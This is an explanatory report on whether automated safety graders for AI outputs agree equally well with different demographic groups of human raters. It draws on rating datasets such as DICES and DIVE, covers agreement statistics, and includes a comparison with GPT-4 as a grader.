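# Fairness across rater groups in automated safety graders for model outputs

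## What does it mean for a safety grader to be fair to groups of raters?

An automated safety grader scores or labels an AI model's outputs for safety. Developers rely on graders because a safety evaluation can include thousands of outputs, too many for people to reread each time a model changes. Human judgement is still the standard, because developers build graders from human ratings, check them against human ratings, or do both. But raters often disagree about whether an output is safe. Sometimes the disagreement is between groups, and raters of one country, age band or ethnicity tend to accept an output that raters of another tend to call unsafe. A grader that follows the pooled ratings can then match one group's judgements well and another's badly. Fairness to rater groups concerns how closely the grader's verdicts match each group's ratings, taken separately.

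According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and the results help developers decide whether the model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should address. In a simple design, the model responds to a set of prompts, a grader gives each output a verdict, and the headline score is the share of outputs judged "safe". If a group's judgements have little influence on the grader, they also have little influence on that score and the decisions based on it.

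### Three forms of grader

A trained classifier is a model whose parameters developers adjust until it predicts the labels on a set of examples. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Polish. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, and the classifier learned to place a text in any of five categories, such as hate, crime and self-harm. The texts were user prompts and social media posts, so this is strictly a content filter, but a developer would build a classifier for model outputs in the same way. Such classifiers can be small and take little compute to run (the two versions of Bielik Guard have about 0.1 and 0.5 billion parameters).

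A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the output together with written instructions, often a safety policy, and returns a verdict. OpenAI used such graders in its system card for GPT-5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests) to check whether outputs were unsafe under the company's own policy. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the rate at which the model's responses and actions stay within company policy. OpenAI warns in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons directly from a written policy, OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better.

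A reward model learns from raters who see two outputs, a and b, and choose the better one. The model assigns each output a score s, and training adjusts the scores so that σ(s(a) − s(b)) predicts how often raters choose a, where σ converts any number into a probability. Developers mostly use reward models to train other models, but they can also use the score as a safety grade by setting a cut-off. How well this works depends on what raters meant by "better", because a high score is weak evidence of safety if they were choosing the more helpful output.

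*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader in current use, built for a benchmark of models that take both text and images. The benchmark has 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries. Each prompt pairs an innocuous text with an innocuous image, and the hazard depends on the combination and the country. For example, a question about packing an e-cigarette is unremarkable in most countries, but Singapore bans importing e-cigarettes. The grader is an ensemble of prompted language models. It receives the text, the image, a description of the image, the country and the tested model's output, and it returns one verdict on safety and another on cultural appropriateness. If the primary models disagree, a further model breaks the tie, and cases that remain "unsure" go to human raters.

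This grader still makes many errors when measured against the pooled human judgement. On models that produced few violations, it missed 61 to 68% of the violations that human raters had identified, and Parrish and colleagues describe it as a tool for triage and analysis, not a replacement for human adjudication. Differences between rater groups are an additional problem, and a test of overall agreement alone cannot separate them from these errors.

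### Where the information about disagreement goes

Developers turn ratings into a grader in several steps, and at each one they can lose track of who disagreed. In Pluralis, three raters from the relevant country judged each sampled output, and a majority vote merged their ratings into one label. The team used 70% of the labelled data to tune the grader's instructions and 30% to validate them. Wherever the grader departed from the human consensus, an automatic procedure edited the instructions or added a difficult example, repeating until disagreement on the validation data fell below a threshold. This raised safety accuracy by 4.7% in relative terms. The dataset preserves each rater's label, but the team tuned the grader to match the consensus, and a majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict.

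A majority label is the label that most raters gave an item. The usual alternative is to train on a soft label, which is the share of raters who gave each label. Wróbel and colleagues trained Bielik Guard on soft labels, so a text that 66% of raters called hateful had a different target from one that all of them called hateful. Soft labels preserve the amount of disagreement but not the identity of the dissenters, because a share of 66% looks the same whether the other 34% come from every part of the pool or mostly from one group. The standard accuracy measures used in evaluation lose some of the information about the amount of disagreement too. To compute them, the team turned the soft labels back into yes-or-no labels, counting a text as belonging to a category only if at least 60% of raters had put it there.

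Validating a prompted grader can also hide differences between groups of raters. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a grader whose prompts drew on a bank of examples with the full spread of human ratings and the raters' written reasons, but the researchers validated its scores against the mean of five human ratings. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports agreement between a grader and six human raters over 180 comparisons. Pooled agreement was 86.7%, close to the 88.9% between pairs of humans. After correction for chance (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement), the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. This is reasonable evidence that the grader agrees with these raters about as often as they agree with each other. But the pooled figure would be the same whether the errors fell evenly on all raters or mostly on those of one background, so it provides no evidence about groups.

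Information can also be missing before anyone aggregates the ratings. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which presents a collection of chatbot conversations with unusually many ratings each, notes that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If a group makes up a fifth of a pool of 100, three raters drawn at random will include nobody from that group about half the time, and five raters about a third of the time. In other cases the group is not in the pool at all, and no later step can recover its judgements. The Singaporean raters for Pluralis, for example, came from Malay and Tamil cohorts, with no Chinese cohort.

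Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends validating automated graders against human experts. Experts may apply a standard more consistently, but the labels still depend on who is on the panel, as they do with any other group of raters.

### Average loss and worst-group loss

A little notation makes it possible to state the problem exactly. Let x be an output, r a rater and g the group to which the rater belongs. The rating y is 1 if the rater calls x unsafe and 0 if the rater calls it safe. The share of group g that rates x unsafe is q_g(x). If group g supplies a fraction w_g of the ratings on every output, the pooled share is

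q(x) = Σ_g w_g · q_g(x)

This pooled share is the soft label. The majority label is "unsafe" when q(x) is above one half and "safe" when it is below.

Write f(x) for the grader's verdict on x, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, which is the penalty when the verdict is f(x) and the rating is y. In the simplest version the loss is 0 if verdict and rating match and 1 if they differ, so that average loss is just the rate of disagreement. Three quantities follow:

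- Per-group loss, L_g(f): the mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over all ratings from group g.
- Average loss, L_avg(f) = Σ_g w_g · L_g(f): the mean over all ratings, in which each group counts in proportion to the ratings it supplied.
- Worst-group loss, L_worst(f) = max_g L_g(f): the loss for whichever group has the highest.

Average-loss training, the ordinary way to fit a model, minimises L_avg. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises L_worst instead.

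Training on individual ratings to minimise average loss does not by itself solve the problem. Many classifiers, including Bielik Guard, output a probability and are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. For a given model output, the average cross-entropy over all ratings is lowest when f(x) equals q(x). A classifier trained on individual ratings without group information therefore has the same optimal prediction as one trained only on the pooled share.

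### A worked example with three outputs

Take an invented pool of 100 raters, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, all of whom rate the same three outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A rating it unsafe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of B rating it unsafe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Pooled share | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Majority label | safe | unsafe | safe |

The groups agree on the first two outputs and differ on the third, which 24 of the 80 raters in A and 16 of the 20 in B call "unsafe". That is 40 of 100 raters, so the majority label is "safe" and the soft label is 0.40. Both labels would be the same if 32 raters in A and 8 in B, or 40% of each group, had said "unsafe", so neither label shows whether the groups differ.

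Now compare a grader that reproduces the majority labels with one that differs only in calling output 3 unsafe.

| Verdict on output 3 | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Pooled agreement | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 83.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 33.3% (group B) |
| Unsafe | 70.0% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 30.0% (group A) |

The figure for A in the first row is the mean of 90%, 90% and 70%, and the figure for B is the mean of 90%, 90% and 20%. Pooled agreement weights the two groups 80 to 20. Changing the verdict on output 3 to "unsafe" lowers pooled agreement by 6.7 points, so a developer who looks only at the pooled figure will keep "safe". A developer who looks at worst-group loss will prefer "unsafe", though only narrowly, and A then becomes the worse-served group. A developer who wants the two groups to have equal agreement has no reason to prefer either verdict, because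 the gap is 16.7 points both ways. Different ideas of fairness can therefore lead to different verdicts on the same ratings.

Raw agreement figures can mislead unless they are compared with the highest agreement any grader could reach, since a group whose members often disagree with one another will show low agreement with any grader. Because of this disagreement, no set of single verdicts can match more than 83.3% of A's ratings or 86.7% of B's. The majority labels reach the maximum for A and fall 20 points short of it for B.

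The majority label also depends on how many raters are recruited from each group. If opinions within each group stay the same, the pooled share on output 3 exceeds one half when group B makes up more than 40% of the pool. In an evenly split pool, the share would be 0.55 and the label would be "unsafe".

### Rater groups, target groups and languages

Fairness to rater groups is easy to confuse with fairness to target groups, the people an output is about. A test of fairness to target groups might check whether the grader makes more mistakes on outputs about a religious minority than on outputs about others, for instance by flagging harmless mentions of the minority. A test of fairness to rater groups would check whether the grader's verdicts match the judgements of raters who belong to that minority as well as they match those of other raters, on outputs about any subject. A grader can pass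 either test and fail the other. For example, it might treat jokes about all religions alike but apply a threshold for offence that only one group of raters shares.

Research on toxicity, which is older than research on safety graders, has studied both differences between rater groups and bias against dialects. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters who identified as neither. They also cite Halevy and colleagues, who examined how bias against African American English passes from annotations into hate speech detectors. A detector could have this dialect bias regardless of who the raters were.

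Equal performance across languages is separate from fairness to rater groups. A grader could be equally accurate in every language, measured against majority labels, and still agree more with the same age group or gender in each. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tests six language models as graders on about 350 safety prompts in six languages, and finds that different models often give contrasting verdicts on the same input. Because the study deliberately uses no human reference labels, it can show that graders are unreliable, but not which raters they agree with.

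In practice, language and rater group often change together. Agreement among the Korean raters in Pluralis, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), was above 0.9 on English prompts and about 0.5 on Korean ones. This difference could come from the language, the prompts or the raters. Raters from a commercial vendor judged the English prompts, while nine research partners, eight of them graduate students, judged the Korean ones. Some of the Korean prompts were also rewritten versions with more social context.

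### Why raters disagree

The right response to a gap between groups depends on its cause, and measuring the gap does not identify the cause. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic attributes as stand-ins for social experiences that shape people's opinions but are hard to measure directly. Wróbel and colleagues attribute disagreement to ambiguity, cultural context and individual moral intuition. Four causes are worth distinguishing when building a grader.

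Raters with different values can understand an output and its likely effects in the same way and still disagree about whether the harm is serious enough to matter. More careful labelling will not remove this disagreement, so the developer has to keep it in the data and choose openly how the grader should treat it.

Raters may disagree because the instructions are ambiguous. For example, Pluralis includes a question about giving a clock as a gift, which is physically harmless but taboo in Chinese cultural contexts because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Raters who can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" might disagree about this even if they agree on every fact. The remedy is to clarify what raters are asked, as Parrish and colleagues did by asking about safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

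Raters may lack context. A rater who does not know that Singapore bans e-cigarette imports may well rate advice to pack one for a trip there as safe. In this case, the developer should tell raters the law and the location, or recruit raters who know them. Retraining the grader to give equal weight to informed and uninformed ratings would make the grader worse.

Finally, some ratings are careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of 123 raters from one part of their dataset, for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither sign depends on whether a rater agrees with the majority. This matters because, in the worked example, a filter that removed raters who often disagree with the majority would discard raters from B who had done the task properly.

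The pattern across outputs can help tell these causes apart. If a fifth of each group answered at random, the shares on output 3 would move from 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.34 and 0.74, so carelessness spread evenly over the pool makes a real gap look smaller. Carelessness concentrated in B would pull B's shares towards one half on all three outputs. B matches A exactly on outputs 1 and 2, so careless rating is an unlikely explanation for output 3. The ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the cause is values, instructions or context. To find out, the developer would have to add the missing facts, clarify the question and ask the same people to rate the output again.

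If the grader's job is to apply a company's policy, as in OpenAI's evaluations, and the policy clearly permits output 3, a developer could fairly call B's ratings of it errors. But the policy will often be unclear on a case, and groups may interpret words such as "harmful" or "hateful" differently. B's raters may also understand the policy and reject it. Better instructions could then bring their ratings into line with the policy without changing their view of the output, and the developer would need to decide whether the grader should match those ratings or the raters' own view.

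## On which model outputs do rater groups disagree about safety?

Researchers need many people to rate the same output, and a record of who gave each rating, to find the outputs that rater groups disagree about. Aroyo and colleagues published DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that has both, and several teams have analysed it. DIVE, a newer dataset, has both for generated images. People deliberately provoked most of the outputs in both datasets, so the data can show which kinds of outputs rater groups disagree about, but not how often they would disagree about outputs from ordinary use.

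### The DICES ratings

The conversations come from a corpus of about 8,000 exchanges, none longer than five turns, between an early Google chatbot and people instructed to provoke it into an undesirable or unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from it. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in the United States and India who each saw only part of the set. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, and its raters, all in the United States, each judged every one, so most comparisons between groups use this set. About 22% of its conversations concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender.

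In DICES-350, raters judged the chatbot's last reply against 16 criteria in five categories: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy on polarising topics and endorsements. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each. A rater's overall judgement is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if no answer is "yes" but at least one is "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. Just over 60% of the overall judgements are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These labels hide some disagreement, because the judgement is "unsafe" whether a rater objects to a celebrity endorsement or to incitement.

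Studies of DICES-350 do not all use the same raters. Aroyo and colleagues, who created the dataset, removed 19 of the original 123 raters and based their results on the remaining 104. Studies that report 123 raters include those 19. Including them can affect comparisons between groups, because Aroyo and colleagues removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters.

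*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes the cleaning in more detail. The team looked for raters who worked unusually fast, gave repetitive answers, or disagreed with the others unusually often, then inspected the response patterns by hand before excluding anyone. If some of the excluded raters had done the task properly, the ratings from the remaining 104 understate the disagreement.

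Homan and colleagues also describe one output on which rater groups differed widely. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The difference between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller. The majority label is "unsafe", so a grader that reproduced it would agree with a larger share of the Black raters than of the White raters.

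Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets together contain only 1,340 conversations, that they recorded few demographic categories, and that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error or poor task design. The chatbot's age also matters, because newer models may fail in ways that divide raters differently.

### Agreement inside a group and across groups

With only about 20 raters in each racial group and 350 conversations, some large gaps will appear by chance. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to check whether a group's ratings have a distinct pattern and applied it to the 104 raters who passed the quality check.

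The method first measures agreement inside the group with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between pairs of raters in the group. D_e is the disagreement expected if each rater's "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" ratings were shuffled at random across the conversations. The second step repeats the calculation for pairs of one rater from the group and one from outside it. Dividing the first result by the second gives the group association index. An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse.

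A permutation test then checks whether the result could be due to chance. The researchers repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving everyone's ratings unchanged, and recalculate the index each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled results that are more extreme than the real one. Unlike many standard tests, this one doesn't assume that ratings are independent, which they aren't here because each rater judged 350 conversations and each conversation has 104 ratings. Testing many groups will still produce some false positives, so Prabhakaran and colleagues report significance both with and without a correction for the number of tests.

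Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result in DICES-350. Among the racial groups, only Latine raters had an index significantly different from 1. Several combinations of race and gender also gave significant results.

| Rater group | Raters | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with others | Group association index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
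| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Every index in the table is significant before the correction, but only White men's is significant after it. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. Their result is the strongest evidence in the analysis that a group has its own pattern, but it comes from nine people. White women's index is on the other side of 1, so combining all White raters would hide both results.

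A group can have a high index without disagreeing with other raters. Latine women agreed with people outside their group more than chance would predict, and that result also remained significant after the correction. Their index is high because they agreed with one another even more.

Which racial group agrees most also depends on the measure. By Krippendorff's alpha, Latine raters are the most cohesive. Aroyo and colleagues also measured the share of each group that gives the group's most common answer, and by that measure White raters agree significantly more than the other groups. A group that nearly always answers "safe" will score high on the second measure, whereas alpha discounts the agreement that this habit would produce by chance.

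Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on ratings of how offensive social media posts are, from 4,309 people in eight world regions. Both age and region mattered in that dataset. This suggests that developers cannot assume the same attributes will matter in every task, although the evidence is about ratings of social media posts, not model outputs or safety graders.

### Separating the rater from the conversation

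The group association index averages over all 350 conversations and cannot identify the ones that cause the disagreement. Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates the influence of the rater, the conversation and the rater's group at the same time. In simplified form, the model gives each judgement a score

z = α + a_r + c_x + Σ_k β_k X_k

where α is now a constant, a_r is how strict rater r tends to be, and c_x is how unsafe conversation x looks to raters in general. Each X_k records whether the rater belongs to group k, and β_k is the effect of belonging to it. A low score makes "safe" the likeliest rating, a middling one "unsure" and a high one "unsafe". A fuller version adds effects for combinations, such as being both South Asian and a woman. The analysis is Bayesian, so the result for each effect is a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. The data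 were 101,286 judgements by 252 raters, from DICES-990 and DICES-350 together.

Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to answer "safe". This could help explain the very low agreement among Asian women in the GRASP results, if the single category "Asian" in DICES-350 included both groups.

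The clearest evidence comes from 656 conversations that experts had sorted into four levels of harm, from benign to extreme. Every group was more likely to rate the worse conversations unsafe, but the size of the increase varied. From benign to extreme conversations, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous raters, but by only 11 percentage points for White raters. The estimated probability that Indigenous raters are more sensitive to severity than White raters is 99%, but the probability that the difference is large is only 23%. South Asian and Latine raters also appeared more sensitive than White raters, though the evidence is less certain. Only ten raters were Indigenous, and they came from peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Mexican Indigenous groups, so a larger sample is needed to confirm the estimate.

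The estimated chance that a South Asian rater would call a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first phase of data collection to 11% in the third. But the third phase used different conversations and different raters, all from the United States, so the drop cannot be attributed to content alone. The paper is also inconsistent about age. Its results section reports about 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each step to an older generation, while its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe". GRASP found no significant age effect in DICES-350, so it remains unclear whether age affects ratings of these conversations.

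### Generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built DIVE from 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants submitted images they considered unsafe. Five raters trained on a safety policy had already judged each pair. The team chose 450 pairs involving bias, 300 that were sexually explicit and 250 that were violent. Within each topic, it prioritised pairs on which those raters were most evenly split, so DIVE contains more contested images than a random sample would.

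Some combinations of race and age in DICES-350 had only two raters. To avoid this, Rastogi and colleagues grouped people by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations. After attention checks, 637 raters remained. Each judged about 50 pairs, and every pair has ratings from at least 20 of the combinations. Raters scored each image twice on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

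Differences between whole groups were statistically significant but small. When a woman and a man rate harm to themselves, the woman gives the higher score with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The widest gap among the ethnic groups is between Black and White raters, where the Black rater gives the higher score with probability 0.57. Between Gen Z and Gen X, the probability is 0.503, which is statistically significant in a dataset of this size but too small to matter in practice.

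Combinations of attributes again revealed more than single ones. Rastogi and colleagues used GRASP's group association index and found values of 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters, 1.30 for Black Millennial raters and 1.06 for Black Gen X raters. The first two remained significant after correction. In DICES-350, neither Black raters as a whole nor any age band had a significant index, so findings from chatbot replies may not hold for images.

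The researchers also simulated ordinary safety evaluations to see which images would get a different verdict from a different panel. They drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and noted the images that only one panel would flag as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that appeared in at least half of the runs. The results depended on the type of content:

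- On bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that the corresponding panels of other raters passed. White panels passed 17 images that non-White panels flagged.
- On violence, South Asian and Black panels flagged images that the others passed. South Asian panels also did so for explicit images.
- Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images than panels of men in every category.
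- Age made little difference for violent or explicit images, but Gen Z panels flagged more bias than older ones.

Those 24 to 28 images are about 5 or 6% of the 450 bias images in the set. The panel's composition therefore changes few verdicts consistently, even among images chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them, but these changes are concentrated among the bias images.

The policy-trained raters also differed most from the diverse pool on bias. Their majority verdict was "unsafe" for 24% of all the images. Among the images that the diverse raters found harmful, the policy-trained raters missed a larger share of the biased ones than of the explicit or violent ones. Two existing safety classifiers also had high miss rates on bias. Part of the difference between the rater groups may come from the scoring, because Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each diverse rater's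 two harm scores, which makes a finding of harm more likely. They also had no demographic information about the policy-trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from the effect of background.

In DICES-350, by contrast, experts tended to be stricter than the other raters. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Together, the two datasets give no reason to expect trained raters to be generally more lenient or stricter than a diverse pool.

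### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the DIVE image ratings more closely, so their results do not independently confirm DIVE's. They compared average scores for the two harm questions, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Rater group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
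| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than its own members did. The groups also differed less when they judged harm to others. The gap between the highest and lowest averages among ethnic groups was 0.39 for harm to self and 0.20 for harm to others, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08. A developer could therefore change how much rater groups appear to disagree by changing whose harm the question is about.

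Wang and colleagues tested whether the groups differed because raters react more strongly to images of people like themselves. They compared female and male raters again without the 350 images tagged as sexual or related to gender, and White and non-White raters again without the 200 images tagged with race or nationality. The differences barely changed, so if the tags were reliable, the identity of the people in the images was not the main cause.

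Raters' optional comments also reveal some causes of disagreement that have little to do with values. Some raters judged the prompt despite instructions to focus on the image. Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain. A request for a man asleep under red paint produced an image in which some raters saw blood. About a third of the raters wrote no comments, so the comments cannot show how common each cause was.

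### Inferring the rules behind ratings

Asking every rater for reasons is expensive, and people cannot always report accurately how they reached a judgement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reasons from the ratings alone. A language model helps compile a list of concepts that may matter for safety, such as a mention of a weapon. For DICES, the researchers added descriptions of what the user and the chatbot do, such as "asks a follow-up question". Another language model marks which concepts occur in each conversation. An algorithm then searches for a short set of rules that predicts when a given rater will answer "unsafe". Each rule is a combination of concepts, and the prediction is "unsafe" if any rule matches and "safe" otherwise. The researchers can then compare two raters, or two groups, by listing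 the rules they don't share.

The researchers first tested the method on five language models that labelled outputs from two safety datasets. The inferred rules, or alternatively a weighted list of concepts, predicted 71 to 83% of the labels. In another test, the researchers told one labelling model to treat weapons as safe and a second to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. This is good evidence that the method can find a clear rule when there is one, but weaker evidence that it can do so for individual people, who may apply a rule less consistently.

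Oesterling and colleagues then fitted rules to all 123 raters of DICES-350, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. They compared each person's rules with a set fitted to the expert labels and found three recurring differences. Some raters misread the task and answered "unsafe" when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to continue with a harmful topic. The instructions did not settle whether changing the subject or asking such a question was acceptable, so raters who objected to either had not clearly made a mistake.

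To compare demographic groups, the researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while Gen X and older raters were more likely to accept it. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough in another conversation, college-educated raters called the reply unsafe, and those with a high school education or less called it safe. For most groups, some rules also picked out conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

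These comparisons use the majority label within each group, so they cannot capture disagreement among its members. The rules can also only explain "unsafe" answers, so they cannot describe a group that stands out for accepting outputs that others reject, as White men did in GRASP. Oesterling and colleagues present the group differences as differences in values, but do not claim that demographic identity causes them. The rules would also differ if one group misread the task more often than another.

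### Variation inside groups

Raters also disagree within demographic groups. Even the most cohesive group in DICES-350, Latine women, reached an alpha of only 0.238, which is much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Among the 48 Black and White raters of the conversation about the lynching tree, the difference between the two groups accounts for about 11% of the variance in whether a rater answered "unsafe". The other 89% is variation among raters of the same race, even though Homan and colleagues picked this output to illustrate a large gap. A grader that predicted a rater's judgement from race alone would often be wrong.

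Demographic attributes also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, 18 of the 25 White raters in DICES-350 belonged to Gen X or older, while 13 of the 23 Black raters belonged to Gen Z, so comparing these raters by race also partly compares them by age. Aroyo and colleagues give different age totals for the same 104 people, so even this overlap is uncertain. DIVE's balanced recruitment largely removes the problem for gender, age and ethnicity, but not for religion, politics or how raters understood the question.

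Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the mention of lynching because of generations of racist violence. That is plausible, but nine White raters also called the reply unsafe and seven Black raters did not. DICES records which criteria each rater thought the reply violated, but not why.

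## Do automated graders agree less with some rater groups than with others?

The two most direct tests both compare language models with the people who rated DICES-350, the set of 350 chatbot conversations. The earlier test found no statistically significant difference in how well the models agreed with each rater group, though it could easily have missed one. In the later test, three graders were acceptable substitutes for a rater drawn from the whole pool but narrowly failed when compared with Latine raters alone. This gives some reason to suspect that graders agree less with some groups, but neither test establishes how large the difference is. Both results also depend heavily on how the researchers measured agreement.

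### Measuring agreement with one group

The simplest measure is per-group accuracy, the share of a group's ratings that the grader's verdicts match. In the earlier notation, this is 1 − L_g(f) when the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Some researchers instead compare the verdict with the group's majority label, which hides any disagreement within the group.

A second measure is the correlation, across outputs, between the grader's score and q_g(x), the share of group g that rates output x unsafe. It is high when the grader ranks and spaces outputs as the group does, but it does not depend on the cut-off above which the grader labels an output unsafe. Suppose 20%, 60% and 80% of a group rate three outputs unsafe, and the grader scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is perfect, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the grader passes all three outputs, including two that most of the group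 rates unsafe.

If the grader outputs a probability, a developer can also measure how far that probability is from the group's ratings, for example by averaging the gap between f(x) and q_g(x). This would detect the error in the last example. It also treats a score of 0.5 as correct when half the group objects.

The earlier worked example shows how the measures compare. Groups A and B agreed on two outputs, but 30% of A and 80% of B called the third unsafe. Take a grader that outputs the pooled shares, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.40:

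| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a cut-off of one half | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Correlation with the group's shares | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Average distance from the group's shares | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Three outputs are far too few for a real evaluation, but the table shows how a developer who saw only the correlation of 0.85 might conclude that the grader suits B well, even though all three measures favour A.

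Comparing groups on any of these measures is difficult because the members of some groups agree with one another more than the members of others. Disagreement inside a group limits the accuracy that any grader can reach, as the worked example showed. Correlation has a ceiling too, because the average of a few raters is a noisy estimate of what their group thinks. If ρ is the typical correlation between two members of a group and n is the number of members who rated the outputs, then even a grader that reproduced the group's underlying opinion exactly would be expected to reach a correlation of only about

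√( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

This is a standard result from test theory, and its effect on DICES-350 is large. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement of 0.218 among nine White men and 0.073 among nine Asian women. If we use those figures as rough estimates of ρ, the ceiling is about 0.85 for the White men and 0.64 for the Asian women, so a perfect grader would appear to fit the second group much worse. Distance is affected similarly. If exactly half of a large group would object to an output, the share recorded from nine of its members will differ from one half by about 0.14 on average, and a perfect grader would appear to be wrong by that amount.

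A developer can deal with this by checking how well a typical person scores on the same measure. The two DICES studies do this in different ways.

### GPT-4 and the DICES raters

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked three OpenAI models to rate the safety of the 350 conversations and compared their ratings with the judgements of 112 raters. The models received most of the instructions the raters saw, but gave a single score from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe) instead of answering each criterion separately. One version of the prompt asked only for the score, and another asked the model to analyse the conversation first.

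GPT-4 did best when it analysed each conversation before scoring it. The researchers counted scores of 3 and above as unsafe, and the resulting verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe. The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4's was higher than that of about four in five raters. GPT-4o reached 0.51 with the same prompt.

This is a good result for GPT-4 as a substitute for the pool, but it provides little evidence about groups. Individual leanings largely cancel out in the average of 112 people's ratings, so a grader can predict that average better than most people do and still match one group's judgements poorly.

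GPT-4 also disagreed with the rater pool in consistent ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer, such as recommending open and honest communication in a relationship. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters accepted. Most of these involved a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or a neutral response to a user's hateful remark. In one conversation, a user was dismissive about the Holocaust and the chatbot asked what the Holocaust was. GPT-4 scored this reply 4 out of 5, while 45.5% of the raters called it unsafe. GPT-4's leniency about advice would disadvantage a group that is especially strict about chatbots giving it more than other groups, but Movva and colleagues did not break these cases down by group.

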